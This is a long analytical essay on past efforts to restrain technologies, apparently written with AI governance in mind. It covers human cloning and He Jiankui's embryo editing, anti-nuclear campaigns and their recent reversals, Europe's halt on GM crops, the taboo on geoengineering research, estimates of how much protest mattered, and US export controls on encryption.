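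Few people strongly want a human clone. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, which work far better. That leaves people who want a copy of themselves or of somebody who has died. An American lawyer who had lost his baby son financed some of Clonaid's early work, and pet owners pay around $50,000 for a cloned dog. But the market is small, which casts doubt on Tegmark's claim that human cloning could have made somebody a lot of money.

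The moral norm mattered too. In most of Gallup's polls, more than 80% of Americans have called human cloning morally wrong, and governments legislated unusually fast. The norm also helped keep human cloning dangerous, because respectable funders wouldn't pay for attempts to make it safer. We can't easily tell how well the norm would hold if cloning were safe and popular, because every consideration has so far counted against it. In 2005, India's delegate cited doubts about its safety, success, usefulness and ethics together. Most likely, technical failure stopped the few people who were willing to try, while the norm and the lack of customers kept better-equipped laboratories from trying.

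### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that the resulting child and the child's descendants carry the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that guides an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. Scientists discussed limits at a summit in Washington in December 2015, where the organisers said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies said in a report that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

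In 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead with embryo editing. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born that autumn, and he announced their births in November, just before the next summit in Hong Kong. A third child was born later. The experiment had little medical justification, because clinics can already prevent an infected father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes there is no proof the edits protected the children.

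Chinese investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to give blood in place of the fathers, whose infection should have excluded them from fertility treatment. Yet his project documents cited the National Academies report as though it supported him. A norm against embryo editing "until it is safe" is open to this kind of misuse, because somebody has to decide when it is safe, and He decided for himself. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but their disapproval had no effect because none of them raised the alarm publicly.

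More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day of the news, and He's university later dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues got lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because China had no criminal law against implanting edited embryos until 2021.

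Scientists elsewhere disagreed on how to respond. In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called for a global moratorium in *Nature*. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that they wanted governments to agree not to approve pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met", and that the director of the NIH supported them. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, did not sign.

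It is hard to say what He's punishment deterred. Denis Rebrikov, a Moscow biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, first to resist HIV and then to prevent an inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone further. No other birth from a CRISPR-edited embryo has been confirmed. The prospect of prison must have frightened some researchers, particularly in China, but they also had little reason to copy an experiment that had produced flawed edits and worldwide contempt. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

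### A ten-year moratorium and the start-ups

In May 2025, three organisations representing the gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Bruce Levine, a gene therapy professor and former president of one of them, said scientists lacked the tools to make it safe "now and for at least the next 10 years" (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The call has no legal force. Its supporters repeated it that November, after news reports about start-ups, and again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026), which cited little medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions.

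These organisations are giving up little. The alliance has more than 400 members, including companies that develop gene therapies for patients already born, and another scandal like He's could damage their business. Their arguments still deserve consideration, and the one about medical need is strong. Couples who risk passing on a serious disease can usually have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease. According to Wits University's account, every embryo would inherit a disorder only in exceptionally rare cases.

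The safety argument may weaken with time. In 2020 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli tried to repair a blindness gene in human embryos with ordinary CRISPR. It worked about half the time, and in other embryos it deleted long stretches of DNA or destroyed the whole chromosome. Brown (2026) reports in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* that in June 2026 Egli's team changed the genes it wanted without this damage. The team used base editing, a newer method that alters single letters of DNA. Many of the embryos were still mosaics, meaning that only some of their cells carried the edit. This problem is hard to solve because testing all of an embryo's cells would destroy it, so a laboratory can test only a few.

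Private investors are already funding embryo editing, though this problem remains unsolved. Preventive, founded in San Francisco by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, has raised about $30 million. The Independent names its backers as Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband. It also says the company reportedly considered testing in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will not start human trials until it has shown that editing is safe. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

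NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from Origin's New York laboratory, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct a disease mutation. The work is at a very early stage, and they are not starting pregnancies. Tie was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release but says he has no part in the company. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to change the law.

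One couple who donated embryos, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, also invested in Origin. Nicole has an inherited condition that can cause bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF produced one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. Embryo testing is therefore a less complete alternative to editing than the moratorium's supporters suggest, and editing has sympathetic patients who want it, which cloning never had. There may still be too few such patients to support several companies. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told NPR he believes the real business is improving babies. Nobody yet knows which combination of genes to edit for a trait such as intelligence, but investors may be willing to wait.

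Tie also argues that if the technology can be proven safe, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". Many scientists have based their opposition on safety, so their case would weaken if the safety problems were solved. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) describes a related argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, who think that new ways of making edits reversible undermine the traditional prohibition. Objections about inequality, eugenics or human dignity, which also feature in the debate, would still apply if edits were safe and reversible. Better technology could therefore remove only part of the basis for the norm, and nobody knows how many scientists hold each kind of objection.

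Some official positions have already become less settled. South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew its guidelines on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, and a national meeting in October 2026 ended without deciding whether to permit it. Still, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing.

### Which controls reach a private company

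Scientific institutions enforce a norm mostly by withholding things that researchers need, such as funding. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and university scientists who depend on the NIH for their other work have good reason to avoid anything that might break the rule. Preventive, a start-up, doesn't need NIH money. The ban may even have helped start-ups by leaving much of the American field to private funders.

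Journals can refuse to publish, and none published He Jiankui's paper on the twins. Refusal matters to a scientist who needs papers for promotion. It matters less to a company, which mainly needs customers and can announce a birth on YouTube, as He did.

Ethics boards, which review experiments on people, depend on honest applicants and careful members. He Jiankui forged his approval, but even a genuine approval may offer little protection. *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported on a Shanghai study meant to treat a child's own cells, not to edit embryos. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the study despite insufficient evidence that it was safe. In the United States, a company can pay a commercial board to review its work.

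Threatening researchers' careers works better where the state or a university is the main employer. After the death in Shanghai, Chinese authorities fired the two leading researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years. The threat weakens once companies offer similar work. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos at an Oregon university, left in 2025 to help launch a biotech company. But a start-up needs experienced embryologists and respected advisers, and some of them will not want their colleagues to condemn them too.

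Licences and laws apply regardless of who is paying. Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and suppliers sell CRISPR materials to laboratories everywhere. The moratorium's supporters want to restrict equipment and materials, but fertility clinics look like a better place to enforce limits, because a pregnancy requires doctors and embryologists who can lose their licences. In the United States, a clinic would also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a trial. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending bills to forbid the agency from considering trials that involve edited embryos, but it has to renew the provision every year.

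The American provision also applies only within the United States. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy for whom he had used a donor's mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA, to replace the mother's faulty ones. He had transferred the embryo in Mexico because the provision covers this technique too. The following year the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure. According to Fortune (2025), 70 countries outlaw embryo editing or block it by restricting funds. Many others do not, and the bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism".

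An edited child looks like any other, so a government would probably learn of a violation only from the parents, the staff or the company. The world found out about Lulu and Nana largely because He Jiankui wanted credit for editing them. Parents who paid for a secret procedure abroad would have good reason to keep quiet, but a company that wanted more customers would have to advertise.

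## Nuclear power, modified crops and solar geoengineering: protest against civilian technologies

People who campaigned against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops faced established industries. They also asked the public to give up more than opponents of human cloning did, because everyone wants electricity and food, while hardly anyone has ever wanted a human clone. Solar geoengineering has almost no industry behind it, but it might reduce the harm from climate change. Campaigns against all three technologies got results, though nuclear power is now regaining support in several countries that had rejected it.

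### How American reactors became too expensive

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted American reactors, projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Congress never banned nuclear power and campaigners never defeated it nationally, but they had more success against individual plants. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, traces the movement against nuclear power to the early 1960s, when local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco.

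A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could demand hearings at both stages and then go to court. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had to review each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly, which gave opponents more to contest. Delay was expensive because utilities borrowed heavily to build reactors and earned nothing from them until they were running. Regulators also changed the safety rules during construction, so builders sometimes had to redo finished work. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

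The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme example. Its owner first expected it to cost less than $100 million but spent more than $5 billion. By then regulators required an evacuation plan for every plant. The county government concluded that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to help write a plan. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the finished plant to the state for one dollar, and the plant never operated commercially.

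Protesters were not the only cause of this. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled many orders for purely financial reasons. Heninger is unsure whether activists deliberately made reactors unaffordable or whether regulators had no incentive to care if anyone built them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames the failure of earlier American revivals on construction delays, cost overruns, and worries about safety and waste. Since 1978, utilities have started and finished only two reactors, both at Vogtle in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late, and cost about $35 billion in total.

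### What campaigners made of three accidents

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear health effects. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and that May about 65,000 people marched in Washington. The government tightened its safety rules but did not shut the industry down.

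The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. The reactor was a Soviet design with dangerous flaws and no strong containment building. Many Western Europeans saw the accident as a reason to have no reactors at all, though it could also be taken as an argument for better ones.

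In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, and they melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, but many more people, mostly elderly, died because of the evacuation. Outside Japan, the accident had its greatest political effect in Germany, even though tsunamis are not a serious risk there.

German campaigners had been organising since the mid-1970s, when they occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. Their movement helped create the Green Party, which joined the national government in 1998 and negotiated a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed that policy in 2010 by extending the lives of the plants, which was worth about €73 billion to the energy companies. Within days of Fukushima, she suspended the extension. Two weeks later, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to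 lead the state government, ending nearly six decades of rule there by Merkel's party. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

The British public saw the same pictures from Fukushima, but the government went on planning new reactors. The accident seems to have changed policy in Germany because alarmed voters already had an anti-nuclear party to vote for, and Merkel was afraid of losing to it.

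### Why France and Italy diverged

France committed to nuclear power in 1974, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and the state-owned utility, EDF, built reactors in series to a few standard designs. Opponents had few chances to intervene in the licensing process. Tens of thousands of them marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one died when police drove them back. In 1981 the new Socialist president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff that Bretons had fought, but he kept the rest of the programme. By the time of the Chernobyl accident, reactors were generating about two-thirds of French electricity.

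Italy had four reactors, which supplied only a small share of its electricity. Its constitution lets voters repeal laws by referendum, and anti-nuclear campaigners used this power in November 1987. The three questions were technical and did not ask whether to close the plants, but the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80% of the vote on each, and the government treated the result as a vote against the whole industry. The last two plants closed in 1990. A later government called the decision a terrible mistake and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

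So the French may not have liked nuclear power much more than the Italians did. They had no comparable way to vote against it, and after a decade of construction, giving it up would have meant losing most of their electricity supply. Italians could give up their reactors with little loss and import electricity, much of it from French reactors.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

On 23 September 2026 Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains that the law does not authorise any reactors. The law gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. In a poll that June, about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.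 In 2021 only a third were willing even to reconsider nuclear energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025 under its "nuclear-free homeland" policy. On 28 November 2026 its citizens voted to abandon the policy by 62% to 38%, or 7.4 million votes to 4.6 million (Eurasia Review, *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy*, 2026). The ruling party had opposed nuclear power for decades, but in March President Lai Ching-te had backed restarting two plants. According to ABC Color's *Taiwán respalda en referéndum el regreso de energía nuclear* (2026) ("Taiwan backs the return of nuclear energy in a referendum"), his reasons were AI's demand for electricity, a European Union charge on carbon-intensive imports, and the danger of relying on fuel that arrives by sea.

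Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and its government is now negotiating to buy the country's plants from the energy company Engie. Fifteen of the EU's 27 members belong to a group that promotes nuclear power, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance*. Swiss voters banned new plants in 2017 and will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift the ban. Opponents of lifting it say they collected more than 131,800 signatures, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss referendum against new nuclear power stations submitted in Bern*.

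Nobody has disproved the old objections to nuclear power, and Italy still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste. But doing without reactors became harder, first when Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe lost much of its gas supply, and then as data centres began to need more power. In *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, Jamison (2026) describes large technology companies suddenly embracing the industry. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island when it reopens. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the American government is endangering safety by rushing reactors through licensing, even though reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop.

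Lifting a ban on nuclear power may be easier than building a plant. Industry estimates put a single small reactor in Italy at $3.5 billion to $7 billion before grid costs, and an energy adviser quoted by the Los Angeles Times expects the new law to show how few investors are interested. Countries that stopped building reactors also lost the experience that usually makes a technology cheaper, so past opposition still makes new plants more expensive.

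### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

GM crops reached Europe at a bad moment. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected humans. That autumn the first American shipments of GM soybeans arrived, already mixed with ordinary ones, and Greenpeace activists met the ships. The American company Monsanto had modified the soybeans to survive its own weedkiller, which helped farmers but did nothing for the people who would eat them.

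Shoppers had earlier accepted some GM food. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold tomato purée labelled as genetically modified, and it sold well because it was cheaper. The soy, by contrast, was in thousands of processed foods and was hard to avoid. In August 1998 a scientist named Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later found his experiment badly flawed, but by then newspapers were running campaigns against "Frankenstein foods". Activists pulled up test plots, and farmers in France destroyed stocks of GM seed.

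Retailers gave in to the protests before governments did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. Most of its rivals followed within about a year, as did large manufacturers in Britain such as Nestlé and Unilever. The companies gave up very little, because GM ingredients saved them hardly any money and ordinary soy was available from Brazil. No chain wanted to be the last selling food its customers were reading about.

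EU governments vote on each new GM crop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to do it. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, when the new rules were in force and it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had broken trade law.

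Nobody had shown that an approved GM crop had harmed anyone. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. This made little difference to the public. Many opponents had objections that feeding trials couldn't resolve, such as that companies owned patents on seeds or that altering food in this way was wrong.

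More than twenty years after the halt ended, European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soy every year to feed its animals, and the meat doesn't have to be labelled. The norm against GM food is much weaker where people can't see the product.

### Why the United States went the other way

American regulators decided in 1992 that food from a GM plant needed no special approval or label if it was otherwise much like ordinary food. Farmers adopted the crops quickly from 1996, so Americans had been eating them for years before most had heard of them. American officials had not recently misled the public about beef. Federal agencies also made the decision, and they had less reason to fear voters than the European ministers did. Farmers and grain exporters firmly supported the companies.

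American campaigners still had some success when they could put pressure on a company's customers. Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other buyers turned it down. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because North American farmers worried that Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. European opinion influenced what Americans grew, but only for crops the companies could do without. GM maize and soy, which are used mostly for animal feed and industry, were never at risk of being withdrawn.

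The EU is loosening its rules for gene-edited plants, which usually contain small changes to their own DNA rather than genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that these plants fall under the GM law. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Suppliers would have to label the seed but not the food. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would not qualify, and organic farmers could not use the exempted plants. The old law still covers gene-edited plants in late 2026, because the exemption can apply only after formal adoption and a transition period. It will continue to cover the traditional GM crops that the protesters fought.

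### The taboo on geoengineering research

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray sulphur dioxide or other particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Volcanoes do this naturally. Sulphur cools the Earth about fifty times more effectively at that height than lower down, according to Skeptical Science's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question*. But spraying would disturb rainfall, might damage the ozone layer and would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. If a government began spraying and India's monsoon then came late, it would be hard to prove that the spraying had not caused the delay.

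Scientists have discussed solar geoengineering since at least 1974, but for three decades most avoided publishing on it. They feared that politicians would cut emissions less if they thought a technical fix was available. This objection is called "moral hazard", an insurance term for the carelessness of people who are protected from the consequences. The economist Gernot Wagner complains in *Geoengineering* that people usually misuse the term.

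Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, weakened the taboo in 2006. He wrote in the journal *Climatic Change* that governments were right to clean up sulphur pollution, which kills people at ground level, but that it also cools the planet. He wanted scientists to study whether a much smaller amount in the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. He wrote that large emission cuts would be better but looked like "a pious wish". Some colleagues had urged him not to publish. Heninger's study of geoengineering, also published as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reports that scientists published one or two papers a year on the subject before Crutzen's article and more than fifty a year by 2009. Frustration with climate talks probably contributed to the increase, but a less eminent author would have found it harder to make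 the subject respectable.

Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. In September 2011 British researchers announced SPICE, which would have tested equipment by pumping a little water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up. They postponed the test within two weeks. On the day they postponed it, the ETC Group, an environmental organisation, published a letter against it that more than fifty groups eventually signed. The following spring the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. The reason he gave was a conflict of interest rather than the opposition, as some of the engineers involved had applied for a patent on a similar balloon.

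Scientists on Harvard's more ambitious project, SCoPEx, eventually wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The 2021 flight in Sweden that the Saami Council opposed would not have released any particles, but an advisory committee put it on hold about a month after the protest letter. Harvard formally ended the project in 2024 without ever flying the balloon. The critics were right that nobody had shown the technology to be safe, but scientists could hardly learn more about its safety without testing it.

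Some official attitudes have softened since. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. The Royal Society, in a report quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), judged that well-coordinated solar geoengineering could ease "many, but not all" of the harms of climate change, but that careless use could make them worse in some regions. Tennessee and Florida, however, have banned solar geoengineering, partly because of conspiracy theories about aircraft trails.

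Private firms have been less inhibited than universities. Make Sunsets, the start-up that released sulphur in Mexico, used less than ten grams per flight, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban in January 2023. The company carried on in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to the public. Stardust, a more serious business founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particle and hopes governments will pay it to cool the Earth. The academics behind SPICE and SCoPEx would have published their results, but CleanTechnica (2026) complains that these companies are operating without any governance and have no legal obligation to submit to public scrutiny.

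### How much difference protest made

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in protests against AI, tried to estimate the effect of protest on these and several other technologies. His figure for each case is the probability of the outcome given the protests minus its probability without them.

| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain strengthens its climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
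| Harvard cancels SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe halts approvals of GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| British researchers cancel SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs at home, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| The superpowers sign arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
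| Governments tighten the world rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The figures are low because other causes also contributed to these outcomes. CFCs were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, and in 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the warning, which helped bring about the first American restrictions. A decade later Friends of the Earth organised boycotts of British aerosols. By then scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes, so the treaty that phased out CFCs would probably have become stricter anyway. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. But American money and diplomacy did more than the movement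 to persuade the newly independent country to give up the missiles it had inherited.

Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and the ranges are his own judgement. A reader also pointed out an error in his first version. He had subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, as though the protests had made the outcome certain, when it may not even have been likely. If a halt had a 60% chance with protests and a 40% chance without them, the protests added 20 percentage points, but his original method would have given 60. Harrison accepted the correction and changed his definition.

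He also looked mainly for cases in which somebody had restrained a technology and protest might have helped. The table leaves out French nuclear power and American soybeans, so we can't use it to estimate how often such protests succeed. It is more useful for comparing the cases. The highest figures for a technology are for SCoPEx and GM crops, where the people who had to decide lost little by stopping, and I know of nothing in the histories that contradicts that order.

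Another reader objected that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered uniquely important for competing with other countries. Harrison replied that the relevant figure is how much companies actually spend. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and German energy companies lost a great deal of money despite their influence. He agreed that AI matters more strategically than his examples. No country thought that having fewer reactors than Germany would make it lose a war. The objection has also become stronger since then, because OpenAI is now worth many times the roughly $30 billion that Harrison cited.

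### Who pays when a fear is mistaken

Nuclear power kills about 0.03 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting accidents. Gas kills about 3 and coal about 25, mostly through air pollution. AI Impacts uses these figures to estimate what the United States lost by making reactors so expensive. Generating a fifth of the country's electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would prevent roughly 20,000 early deaths a year, or about 2,000 if it replaced gas instead. The lower figure is closer to the present loss, because American utilities have already closed many coal plants. AI Impacts also estimates that nuclear power would save $16 billion a year compared with coal, but this assumes that Americans could build reactors about as cheaply as South Koreans do.

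The German figures are firmer because Germany actually closed its plants. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, whose study AI Impacts cites, compared what happened after the first closures with what would have happened without them. Shutting about half of the country's nuclear capacity raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, mostly from coal plants. It reduced the costs of accident risk and waste by about $0.2 billion. The people who died could not have known that the phase-out was responsible, so they had no reason to protest against it.

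Companies also had little reason to campaign for them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to the public, and a utility can't charge for it. By contrast, when an accident causes harm, it is obvious who was hurt and who is to blame.

These numbers would not have changed some opponents' minds. In 1977 the writer Jerry Mander argued that anyone who accepts nuclear plants must also accept "a techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to guard them, a line that Commonweal quotes with approval. His objection is political, so death rates can't refute it, but a movement that wins on such grounds still causes the deaths.

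The people who rejected GM crops were mostly well fed. In 2002, with nearly three million Zambians facing hunger, their government refused American food aid because it contained GM maize. The government cited safety and also feared that GM seed would spread and the country would lose its exports to Europe. Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A to children who might otherwise go blind or die, has been in development since the 1990s. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of delays to the rice. Opponents were only partly to blame for them, because the first version contained too little of the nutrient and some later ones yielded poorly. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and farmers' groups sued.

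It is too early to say whether the fear of solar geoengineering is mistaken. AI Impacts estimates that spraying would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring about a thousand times as much in benefits by mid-century, but the estimate of benefits relies on models, because nobody has tried it. Vote Earth Now's *Will geoengineering buy us time to cut carbon emissions* quotes David Keith, who helped to lead SCoPEx, as saying that the benefits would "come most to the world's poorest". The poorest would also suffer most if spraying disrupted the rains they need for farming, or if a government started spraying and then suddenly stopped, because the suppressed warming would return within years.

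## Encryption, shared music and gun files: attempts to restrict what anyone can copy

Computer files are much harder to stop than nuclear plants or shipments of modified soybeans, whose opponents could occupy the building site or meet the ships. Anyone who has a file can make a perfect copy for almost nothing. Governments and companies have still tried to restrict encryption software, recorded music and gun designs, while most of the activists in these disputes wanted the files to spread.

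### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods almost to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a technique called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key that unscrambles it. Two strangers can therefore exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a password.

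American law classed encryption as a munition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history published by a think tank that favours strong encryption, explains that Americans could use it freely at home but needed a licence to export it. Officials usually refused a licence for keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to search through. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

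In 1991 Senator Joe Biden put language into a bill saying that the government should be able to recover the text of encrypted messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, hurried to finish a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) before such a measure became law. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls that he missed five mortgage payments while writing it. That June he gave the program to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network used by political activists worldwide. The other posted it on a public message board with the label "US only", which had almost no effect, although Zimmermann had thought it would keep the program in the country. Volunteers abroad adapted and translated the program, and by September 1992 it existed in about ten foreign languages.

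US Customs opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 over the spread of his encryption program, PGP. Prosecutors dropped the case three years later without giving a reason, and a conviction could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular. He was afraid of the law but thought publishing the program was right. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) also admits that he had wanted it to spread everywhere, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but couldn't say so at the time because it would have helped to prove intent.

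### The Clipper chip and the courts

In 1993, the Clinton administration tried a compromise called key escrow. Government engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies kept a copy of each chip's key. Police with a court order could obtain the key and listen. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped it would become the standard.

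Privacy groups, engineers and businesses all objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could bypass the police access and still encrypt their calls. Kehl and colleagues call this the death blow to the chip. Key escrow survived another three years, as officials proposed that private companies hold the keys and offered easier exports to firms that cooperated. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such systems, though it is unclear how many meant to deliver them.

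Meanwhile, some cryptographers went to court. Phil Karn had asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the program code printed in it. The State Department allowed him to export the book but not the disk. The makers of PGP used the same distinction in 1997, when they printed the program's code in books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

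Karn lost his case, but Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, won a ruling from a federal judge in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999, then withdrew its ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case ended in 2003 with a ruling that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the Constitution protects source code but that national security can outweigh the protection. The courts made the controls harder to defend but never permanently struck them down.

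### Why business defeated the controls

Companies such as Microsoft wanted to sell the same software everywhere, and by the mid-1990s business customers expected it to include strong encryption. The rules forced companies to make a weaker version for foreigners, and many found it cheaper to sell Americans the weak version too. Customers abroad could buy elsewhere. A 1993 industry survey counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a later survey, found that development was still spreading to more countries. By then, according to Kehl and colleagues, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products that were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

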